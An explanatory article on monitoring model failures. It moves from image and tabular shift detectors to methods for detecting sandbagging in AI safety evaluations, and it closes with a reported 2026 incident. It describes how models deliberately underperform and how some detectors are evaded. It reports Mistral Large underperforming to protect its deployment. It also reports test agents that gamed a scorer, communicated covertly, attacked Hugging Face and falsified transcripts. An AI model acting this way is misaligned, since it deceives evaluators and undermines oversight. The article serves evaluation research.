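If rotating an image by two degrees changes a model's prediction, that prediction seems unreliable. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to each image, including a slight rotation, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

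Consistency was worse than the maximum softmax probability at catching ordinary errors. On pretrained convolutional networks with a new final layer, consistency had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax, and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

The reason is that a label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where γ is the gap between the two highest logits and Δ is the change in the logits. With logits of 4 and 1, the gap is 3, so the change must have a length of at least 2.12 (for example, the first logit falls by 1.5 and the second rises by 1.5). The monitor already knows the gap from the original image. Consistency adds information only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same gap, and they barely did. When Kalita and Singh held the gap fixed, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

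Consistency was more useful when the classifiers' confidence was misleading. When an attacker altered images by at most 2/255 per pixel, consistency separated them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83. The softmax score got 0.37, which is worse than chance because the classifiers tended to be more confident about the attacked images. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but those attacks succeeded much less often.

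A model's predictions can also be stable but wrong. On retinal scans, one network was right only 63% of the time but kept its label after 91% of the changes. A network that had fully reverted to a constant prediction would never change its label, so this check would rate its answers as reliable.

### Variation in meaning across answers

Language models can express the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of confidence in the answer. A monitor can sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups, often called semantic entropy.

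Suppose a model gives five answers to a question about someone's birthday. If they are five wordings of "3 March", there is one group and the entropy is 0 bits. If they are five different dates, there are five groups and the entropy is about 2.3 bits. Treating each wording as a separate group would give about 2.3 bits in both cases.

Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers should reveal made-up answers when the model guesses differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. This method can't detect a false answer that the model repeats every time. It can also raise a false alarm for questions with many right answers, such as "Name a river in France", and it needs a reliable way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

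Low variation among a model's answers doesn't imply that the question is familiar. When Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't recognise a name and declines to answer, its responses could all have the same meaning. Declining is a good outcome, but a monitor that uses variation to detect unfamiliar questions would miss this one.

### No detector wins everywhere

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The versions were all trained on ImageNet, but with different methods. No detector was best for every version.

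More accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs only up to the accuracy of the standard network, 76.19%, although many researchers had assumed the relationship was general. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 above it. The second value is too close to zero to be strong evidence of a decline, but it suggests that further gains in accuracy stopped helping. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as blending training images together, seem to compress the features and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

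Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores and found that the best type depended on the target, the size of the shift and the network:

| Target | Convolutional network | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Softmax-type scores | Softmax-type scores |
| Slightly unfamiliar images | Energy and maximum logit | No clear winner |
| Very unfamiliar images | Scores based on feature geometry | Mainly how poorly familiar directions reconstruct the features |

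They also tried to use eight measurements of a new network's features, without any unfamiliar data, to predict which scores would suit it. When they transferred the method from one convolutional architecture to another, the best score on the predicted shortlist came 55–80% closer to the ideal choice than the best single fixed score did.

However, the shortlists contained about 8 of the 22 scores, so they could include a good one by chance. For the least familiar images, the average gap to the ideal was 2.57 for the fixed score, 1.43 for a random shortlist of the same size and 0.50 for the predicted shortlist. Much of the improvement therefore came from using a shortlist, and a user would still have to choose a score from it. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones.

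A detector that succeeds on a benchmark may not succeed in real use, although *SABRE* points out that researchers often assume it will. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a harder test, ran 21 detectors on unfamiliar images taken from ImageNet's validation set. When the threshold was set to get 95% of one group right, every detector got at least 64.4% of the other group wrong on every network. Random scores would get 95% wrong. The network that did best on other datasets had an average error of 21.2% on those and 65.0% on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

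Detectors did even worse when the task was predicting properties of materials. In *MOOD* (2026), which covers 264 settings, every detector that learned without labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Still, declining to predict on the samples they scored as most unusual removed large errors somewhat more often than declining at random.

### A harmless shift that raises the alarm

The shift was harmless for the income model that Nguyen and colleagues applied to women. On this dataset, Adult Income, the model's accuracy is 9.4 percentage points *higher* on the shifted data. Yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors they tested, including the maximum softmax probability and the nearest-neighbour distance, flagged essentially every batch. The data had changed, but a user who took these flags as a warning of lower accuracy would have been wrong.

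An example shows why such mistakes are hard to avoid. Suppose a lender's model is always right about employees and pensioners and always wrong about students. If the applicants change from 45% employees, 45% pensioners and 10% students to 80%, 10% and 10%, the model's accuracy is still 90%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the change in accuracy depends only on the change in the share of cases the model gets wrong. Without labels, a monitor can't identify those cases.

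### CALD: asking a model to contradict itself

Nguyen and colleagues designed CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) to respond more to harm than other detectors do. It uses disagreement, but it briefly fine-tunes the decoder (the last part of a tabular model, which turns features into predictions) instead of training several models.

1. Set aside some familiar rows with known labels, called anchors.
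2. Take a batch of other familiar rows and record the model's predictions for them.
3. Fine-tune the decoder to give the right labels on the anchors while contradicting its recorded predictions on the batch. With two classes, this means training it on the opposite of each prediction.
4. Record the loss on the anchors and restore the original decoder.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with K familiar batches to find the normal range of the anchor loss.
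6. Do the same with a new batch, and raise the alarm if the anchor loss is unusually low.

A *low* loss is the sign that the new rows are unfamiliar. If they resemble the anchors, changing the model's answers on them also tends to spoil its answers on the anchors, which keeps the loss high, whereas if they use different features, the model can change its answers on them and still improve on the anchors, so the loss can fall.

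For a small training step of size η, the anchor loss falls by about η(‖gₐ‖² + gₐ·gₑ), where gₐ and gₑ are the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss. Suppose gₐ = (1, 0). A familiar batch with gₑ = (−0.8, 0.6) would lower the anchor loss by 0.2η, while an unfamiliar batch with gₑ = (0, 1) would lower it by η because the two goals don't interfere.

When the new batch comes from the same distribution as the familiar ones, the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K+1), which is 6% for α = 5% and K = 99. This is because the new anchor loss is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 losses, and CALD raises the alarm only if that loss is among the lowest five or six, depending on how one computes the threshold.

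This bound doesn't apply to harmless shifts, because it assumes no shift. It also doesn't cover the paper's main results, which used K = 50 and learning rates chosen partly with known shifted data. With a fixed learning rate, average detection was similar and the observed false-alarm rates were close to the bound.

A separate theorem guarantees a lower expected anchor loss for shifted batches, but only if their features are nearly perpendicular to those of the anchors. This condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. They also measured the interference between the gradients directly and found it was weaker on shifted data in nine of the ten. That supports the mechanism, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee a lower loss on these benchmarks.

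### How well CALD separates harm from novelty

The tests covered 14 datasets, 15 existing detectors and two tabular models, TabPFN and TabICL. Seven of the datasets had harmful shifts and seven had harmless ones. The table averages the printed results for CALD and three of the other detectors.

| Detector | Harmful batches flagged | Harmless batches left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
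| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination in the table, but its advantage over the softmax score comes entirely from Adult Income, where it raised no false alarms. On the other six harmless shifts, the softmax score did not flag 52% of batches, compared with 50% for CALD. CALD flagged at least 92% of batches from a dataset of diabetes patients, even though the model's accuracy rose by 2.3 points there.

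Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends partly on sample size. Nguyen and colleagues count a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, a statistical threshold based on 1,280 test rows. With four times as many rows, the threshold would halve, and four of the seven harmless shifts would count as harmful. Some of CALD's false alarms would then be correct, and some of the shifts it correctly left unflagged would be misses.

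In a controlled two-dimensional test, CALD mostly ignored a harmless shift of 0.7 standard deviations but reacted to harmless shifts of 2.1 and 7.1, so it still responds to novelty when the change is large enough. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding a second check, which estimates the loss of accuracy from the fall in the model's average confidence, and raising an alarm only when both checks agree. This can reduce false alarms and cannot add any, but it could miss harmful shifts on which the model is confidently wrong.

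Neither check can detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same. For example, a new law might change which applicants qualify for a loan while the applications look the same as before.

### Early warnings for a robot

A robot can begin a task well and fail later, so a useful monitor has to detect when a failure is approaching. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, the model succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

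Simple classifiers, or probes, were trained on OpenVLA's internal activity to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts, the best probe separated the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A version of the stability check, which measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, scored 0.496, no better than chance.

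The AUROC of 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would predict new failures, because Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on the same tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed. The probe might have learned to recognise the point in a task where OpenVLA usually fails, or just how far the task had progressed. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

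A third change, to the colours, caused no failures in 100 attempts, so an AUROC couldn't be calculated. This is odd, since OpenVLA failed 43 times with normal images. It would be worth checking the logs before concluding that this is another harmless shift.

Even the best probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt with normal images. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails under normal conditions too. But the probe runs at every step, so even a low false-alarm rate per step can interrupt a long task several times.

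## What a failure pattern can show in a safety evaluation

A monitor can warn an evaluator that an input is unfamiliar, but the evaluator may also need to know why a model failed. This matters most in safety evaluations, where developers and governments test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. A low score is reassuring if the model lacks the ability, but much less so if it failed because of the test's format, was pursuing a different goal, or was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

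With Bayes' rule, an evaluator can calculate how strongly a pattern of errors favours one cause over another. For sandbagging and missing ability,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pattern | sandbagging) / P(pattern | missing ability)

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is 20 times as likely to lack the ability as to be sandbagging. If 60% of sandbagging models and 10% of incapable ones would produce the failure pattern, seeing it raises the odds of sandbagging from 1:20 to 6:20, which is a rise in probability from about 5% to 23%.

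Nobody knows these percentages well. Evaluators have no large collection of models that sandbagged spontaneously, so researchers mostly measure detection rates on models they instructed or trained to underperform.

### What four causes predict

| Cause | Answers | Repeated attempts | Effect of rewording | Effect of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Near chance, or common misconceptions, with more errors on harder questions | Scattered if the model guesses, consistent if it has a misconception or a default | Small | Small from one example, larger from proper teaching |
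| Unfamiliar format | Often a default, such as one letter, even on easy questions | Usually consistent | Large if the new format is familiar | Large from one example of the format |
| Wrongly learned goal | Skilled, but aimed at something else | Usually consistent | Small, unless it changes which answer the unintended goal favours | Small, unless the examples separate the two goals |
| Sandbagging | Depends on how the model underperforms | Consistent or scattered | Possibly large if it changes whether the model takes the task for a test | Sometimes large from one example |

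These are tendencies. "Help" covers hints, tools, worked examples and a little extra training. If one worked example sharply raises a model's score, missing ability becomes a less likely explanation for the earlier low score, but the cause could still be either a confusing format or sandbagging.

Consistency alone is weak evidence, since it can fit all four causes.

A wrongly learned goal is easiest to recognise when the model shows skill while failing, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. A model has few ways to show such skill on a multiple-choice test. Refusals need to be counted separately, because fine-tuning can make a model decline by default, and this doesn't fit neatly under any of the four causes.

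### Ten right answers out of a hundred

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 10 right. If it guessed at random, the probability of a score this low would be

P(X ≤ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.000137

or about 1 in 7,300. An evaluator who gave the test to 1,000 guessing models would still have a 13% chance of seeing at least one such score, but for a single model, random guessing is a poor explanation.

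A model that scores well below chance might know the right answers and be avoiding them. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Below-Chance Blindness* that clinicians use this reasoning to detect patients who fake memory loss. A patient who remembers nothing should score at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the patient recognises the right answers. Few people who fake memory loss score that low, so the test misses most of them, but it rarely flags an honest patient.

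This reasoning can fail for a model with a simple default. Suppose the right answer is "B" for 10 questions and "A", "C" and "D" for 30 each. A model that always answers "B" gets exactly 10 right every time, without knowing anything about the questions. The calculation above assumed that each answer had an independent 25% chance of being right, so it doesn't apply to this model.

More generally, if a model ignores the questions and picks each letter with a fixed probability q, its expected score is

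30q(A) + 10q(B) + 30q(C) + 30q(D)

which is always between 10 and 30. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, call the lower limit the answer-key floor. A score well below the floor would be evidence that the model's answers depended on the content of the questions. A score of 10 is only *at* the floor, so it could come from a deliberate sandbagger or from a model stuck on one letter.

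### Shuffling the options

An evaluator can separate some of the explanations by shuffling the options in each question and running the test again.

| Model | Expected score, original order | Expected score, shuffled | Letters chosen after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability and guesses | 25 | 25 | Roughly even |
| Lacks the ability and believes common misconceptions | 10 | 10 | Roughly even |
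| Can't handle the format and always answers "B" | 10 | 25 | All "B" |
| Learned to prefer the wrong kind of option, such as the longest | 10 | 10 | Roughly even |
| Sandbags by avoiding right answers | 10 | 10 | Roughly even |
| Sandbags by always answering "B" | 10 | 25 | All "B" |

The model that always answers "B" would usually score between 17 and 33 after one random shuffle. The evaluator can remove this variation by asking each question four times, rotating the options so that the right answer appears once in each position. The always-"B" model then gets exactly 100 of 400 answers right, while a model that keeps avoiding right answers at the same rate gets about 40.

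Shuffling the answer options separates models that follow letters from models that follow content, but either group could include a sandbagger. If a model keeps answering "B", the evaluator could ask for answers in words. If the score then rises to 90, the model had the ability, and the multiple-choice format was probably the problem, although a sandbagger might also score higher because it didn't recognise the new version as a test. If the score stays low, the model may lack the ability or be sandbagging.

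If a model scores 10 in both orders, the evaluator could rewrite the options to be the same length. A model that preferred long options can no longer use length, so its score should reflect its knowledge. A model with misconceptions should keep making the same mistakes, and should also state its misconceptions when the evaluator asks the question without options. A model that avoids right answers would then have to make up a wrong one.

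### Below-chance scores in practice

Cacioli tested the clinical method on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance was 10%. When Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. The method produced no false alarms in the 24 combinations with ordinary or high-stakes instructions.

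Qwen and Phi mostly didn't follow the instruction to underperform, but they could avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics, and Phi's fell to 3.0% in two subjects.

Llama did follow the instruction to underperform, mostly by favouring the letters "E" and "F". Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), rotated the answer options. Llama chose "E" 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after rotation. It got 72.1% of questions right when the answer was "E" and 4.3% when it was "A", compared with 38.0% overall under ordinary instructions. Its preference for certain letters would therefore have put it below chance on a test whose right answers were mostly "A".

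Cacioli suggests looking for a change in how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters. This check would have caught Llama, but Llama was the only model that showed the pattern, and the rate of false alarms is unknown. A model that defaults to one letter because it handles the format poorly would presumably trigger the same alarm.

Much larger models behaved differently. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option questions at a stated fraction of their ability. Both normally scored about 97%. When asked for 60% of their ability, they still scored over 90%, but Claude's score fell to 1.2% when asked for 20%, and Gemini's fell to 1.2% when asked for 30%. Models that ignored the questions would have scored about 25%, so these models must have used their knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

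A test for below-chance performance would have flagged both models at these lowest levels. Someone who saw only the three small models' results might have dismissed the method.

### Failing the easy questions

A weak model should mostly fail hard questions. Item response theory makes this precise by giving the probability that a model with ability θ passes a question as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

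where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1 and θ = 0, a model has an 88% chance of passing an easy question (b = −2) and a 12% chance of passing a hard one (b = 2). Passing the easy one and failing the hard one has a probability of about 78%. The reverse has a probability of about 1.4%, although the total score is the same.

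Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used this method to look for altered behaviour on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every request and sometimes only on certain ones. When set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught at least 80% of the cases in which a model was extra cautious only on certain requests.

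A model that changes its behaviour evenly is harder to catch this way, because its answers can look like those of an ordinary model with a different level of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, which is possible only if evaluators have one.

Exaggerated caution also differs from hiding an ability, so these rates may not apply to capability tests. And a model could fail easy questions for reasons other than hiding an ability, for instance if they contain tables it can't read.

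Gan and colleagues more directly compared the errors of a model trained to score lower with those of a naturally weaker model. On multiple-choice questions, the deliberately weakened model got more easy questions wrong and more hard ones right. When the two had the same accuracy, the letter the deliberately weakened model chose most often made up 46% of its answers, compared with 27% for the naturally weaker model. At the lowest scores, up to 97% of the deliberately weakened model's new errors were the same letter.

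However, people who sorted the mistakes on these questions into categories found no difference between the two models. Letter counts also failed against an adversary who knew about them. On tasks that required structured tool calls, the weakened model's errors resembled the weaker model's much more closely, so a detector that works on multiple-choice questions may be of little use on tests of agents.

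### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed testing for sandbagging by measuring how a model's score changes when random noise is added to its weights. They added noise at 100 strengths, repeated this five times, and divided the best score by the original. Noise usually makes a model worse, so this ratio should stay close to 1. In a sandbagging model, noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the ability, which raises the score.

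In the experiments, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models performing normally, and between 1.18 and 10.29 for models that were underperforming. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right about 96% of the time on models it hadn't seen.

The ratio depends heavily on the starting score. A model that recovers from 60% to 90% has a ratio of 1.5, while one that recovers from 9% to 90% has a ratio of 10.

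Low starting scores could also cause false alarms. If noise changes the favourite letter of the always-"B" model to "A", its score rises from 10 to 30, a ratio of 3, although it has no hidden ability. If 500 noisy copies of a guessing model answered 100 questions independently, the best would get about 38 right by chance, a ratio of about 1.5. To reduce false alarms, the evaluator could choose the best noise on half the questions, measure the improvement on the other half, and shuffle the options throughout.

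The method worked much less well in a later test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a version of it on two models that other researchers on the project had trained to sandbag. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they didn't. It was typically about 2 in models that the researchers had only instructed to sandbag, so the strength of the signal seems to depend on how a model came to sandbag.

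### An auditing exercise

Taylor and colleagues' main experiment, run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, was a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models. Two of these, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm the hidden ability. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, but Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages. The second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained the five models.

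After 160 person-hours, the evaluators had classified only one model correctly. They caught Oak, but they also suspected all three benign models and wrongly concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

The evaluators wrongly concluded that Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The evaluators expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious. They put the probability of sandbagging at 95%, although the contest rules encouraged high figures.

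Cedar's errors made nobody suspicious because they closely resembled a weaker model's. If a capable model's errors match a weaker model's in every respect the evaluator measures, the two probabilities in the odds formula are equal, and the pattern is no evidence either way. The evaluator then has to look inside the model or change the test conditions.

The evaluators used probes trained to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave high readings on Cedar, but double negatives also set them off. In another 80 person-hours, the evaluators were allowed to train the models. They trained the suspect model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the evaluators correctly identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared Maple, but they now missed Oak. They got two of the five models right, slightly below the average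 of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each.

They had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking task where it underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on that task, its score rose by 35 points, though the password raised it by only 13. Some of the gain therefore came from teaching Oak something about the task. The same kind of training raised Baobab's score on GPQA, a science exam, by 10 points, even though Baobab wasn't sandbagging. Training on one example could restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but an improvement after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

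Five models are far too few to estimate detection rates. The other team had designed these models to fool evaluators, so sandbagging that arises by accident could be easier to detect. In a practice round with simpler models, the evaluators identified one of the two sandbagging models and flagged no benign ones.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

Evaluators could also ask a model whether it is sandbagging. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 such yes-or-no questions to ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B gave 3 false confessions and Llama-3.1-8B gave 6, while Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models gave none. Taylor and colleagues found that their sandbagging models gave incriminating answers no more often than their benign ones. A confession may therefore reflect how a model answers odd questions about itself more than how it behaves on tests.

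Reading a model's reasoning is more promising when the model has to work out in writing what to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered questions meant to check that nothing had made the results misleading.

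This method can't be expected to catch a model like Cedar, which learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it. The method also depends on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting how it reached its answer.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models recognised tests and behaved differently as a result. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere.

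Tice and colleagues studied a case in which Mistral Large had a reason to underperform on maths problems. It was told to do its best, but while looking through files it found a note in which the developers said they would not deploy it if it did too well. The model got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. With some kinds of noise added to its weights, it stopped mentioning the note and got all 30 right.

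In the control condition, the note warned that the model would not be deployed if it did *badly*. This is a good design because the problems and the setting stay the same, and only the consequences change. Comparing a model's performance on tests and in ordinary conversations would be less informative, because test questions often have an unusual format, and a model could do worse on them without recognising that it is being tested.

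Telling a model that it is being watched may have little effect by itself. Cacioli used high-stakes instructions to warn the three small models that their answers would be closely scrutinised, and no subject score changed by more than 2.2 percentage points. But those models had no stated reason to do badly, and larger models might respond differently.

### Agents that did not give up

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many of the agents involved had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. Some earlier reasoning models had responded differently,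 writing less as puzzles became too hard for them.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

This behaviour is hard to call simpler than attempting the tasks, because it required more planning and cooperation and went on for days. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a strong agent will respond to an impossible task by stopping, looping or giving a default answer.

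The evidence fits a wrongly learned goal better than the other three causes. The agents lacked a legitimate way to succeed, but that doesn't explain why they attacked another company. They acted skilfully, and their behaviour makes sense if their goal was a passing score rather than the work the score was supposed to measure. An unfamiliar situation may have played some part. However, Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, cites OpenAI as saying that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so communicating this way wasn't a new response to this test.

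The investigation couldn't determine how the agents acquired such a goal, because it covered only their behaviour and reasoning during roughly one week and not the earlier incidents in training.

The incident also shows a problem with judging each run separately. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, at the risk of failing, to get the other agents information about the scorer. In a table of results, each of these runs might look like an agent that gave up early. An evaluator would need the messages between agents to see that it was part of a larger plan.

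Even the transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified some output in about 7% of those the investigators examined. All the falsifications they saw were small. The agents showed a form of evaluation awareness, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of them. The models they used included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous", because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators noticed no lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but weren't confident they would have detected any.

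### What to record

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Those questions are hard to answer afterwards if the evaluator kept only a score. For ordinary test failures as well as serious incidents, a useful record would include:

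- the answer key, the order of the options and every answer, with refusals and unreadable answers counted separately;
- several attempts at each question, with the exact prompt, the sampling settings, the output limit and the reason each attempt ended;
- results on the same questions with the options reordered and in at least one other format;
- scores before and after each kind of help, along with the effect of the same help on models known to be benign;
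- the difficulty of each question for other models, and the tested model's own earlier results;
- proof that each task can be solved, or a note that nobody has checked;
- the model's reasoning, its actions and any messages between agents, stored where the agents can't change them;
- what the developer rewarded in training, and whether the same behaviour appeared there.

If an AI system helps to analyse the records, people should check a random sample of its conclusions against the original transcripts.

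Evaluators should also write down in advance which results would count as evidence for each cause. Before rotating the options, Cacioli publicly set a rule that more than half of Llama's answers should keep the same letter. Only 37.3% did, so the main test was inconclusive, even though the overall share of each letter barely changed. Because the rule was on record, readers can tell that the evidence for a preference for certain letters comes from the supporting analyses, not the main test.
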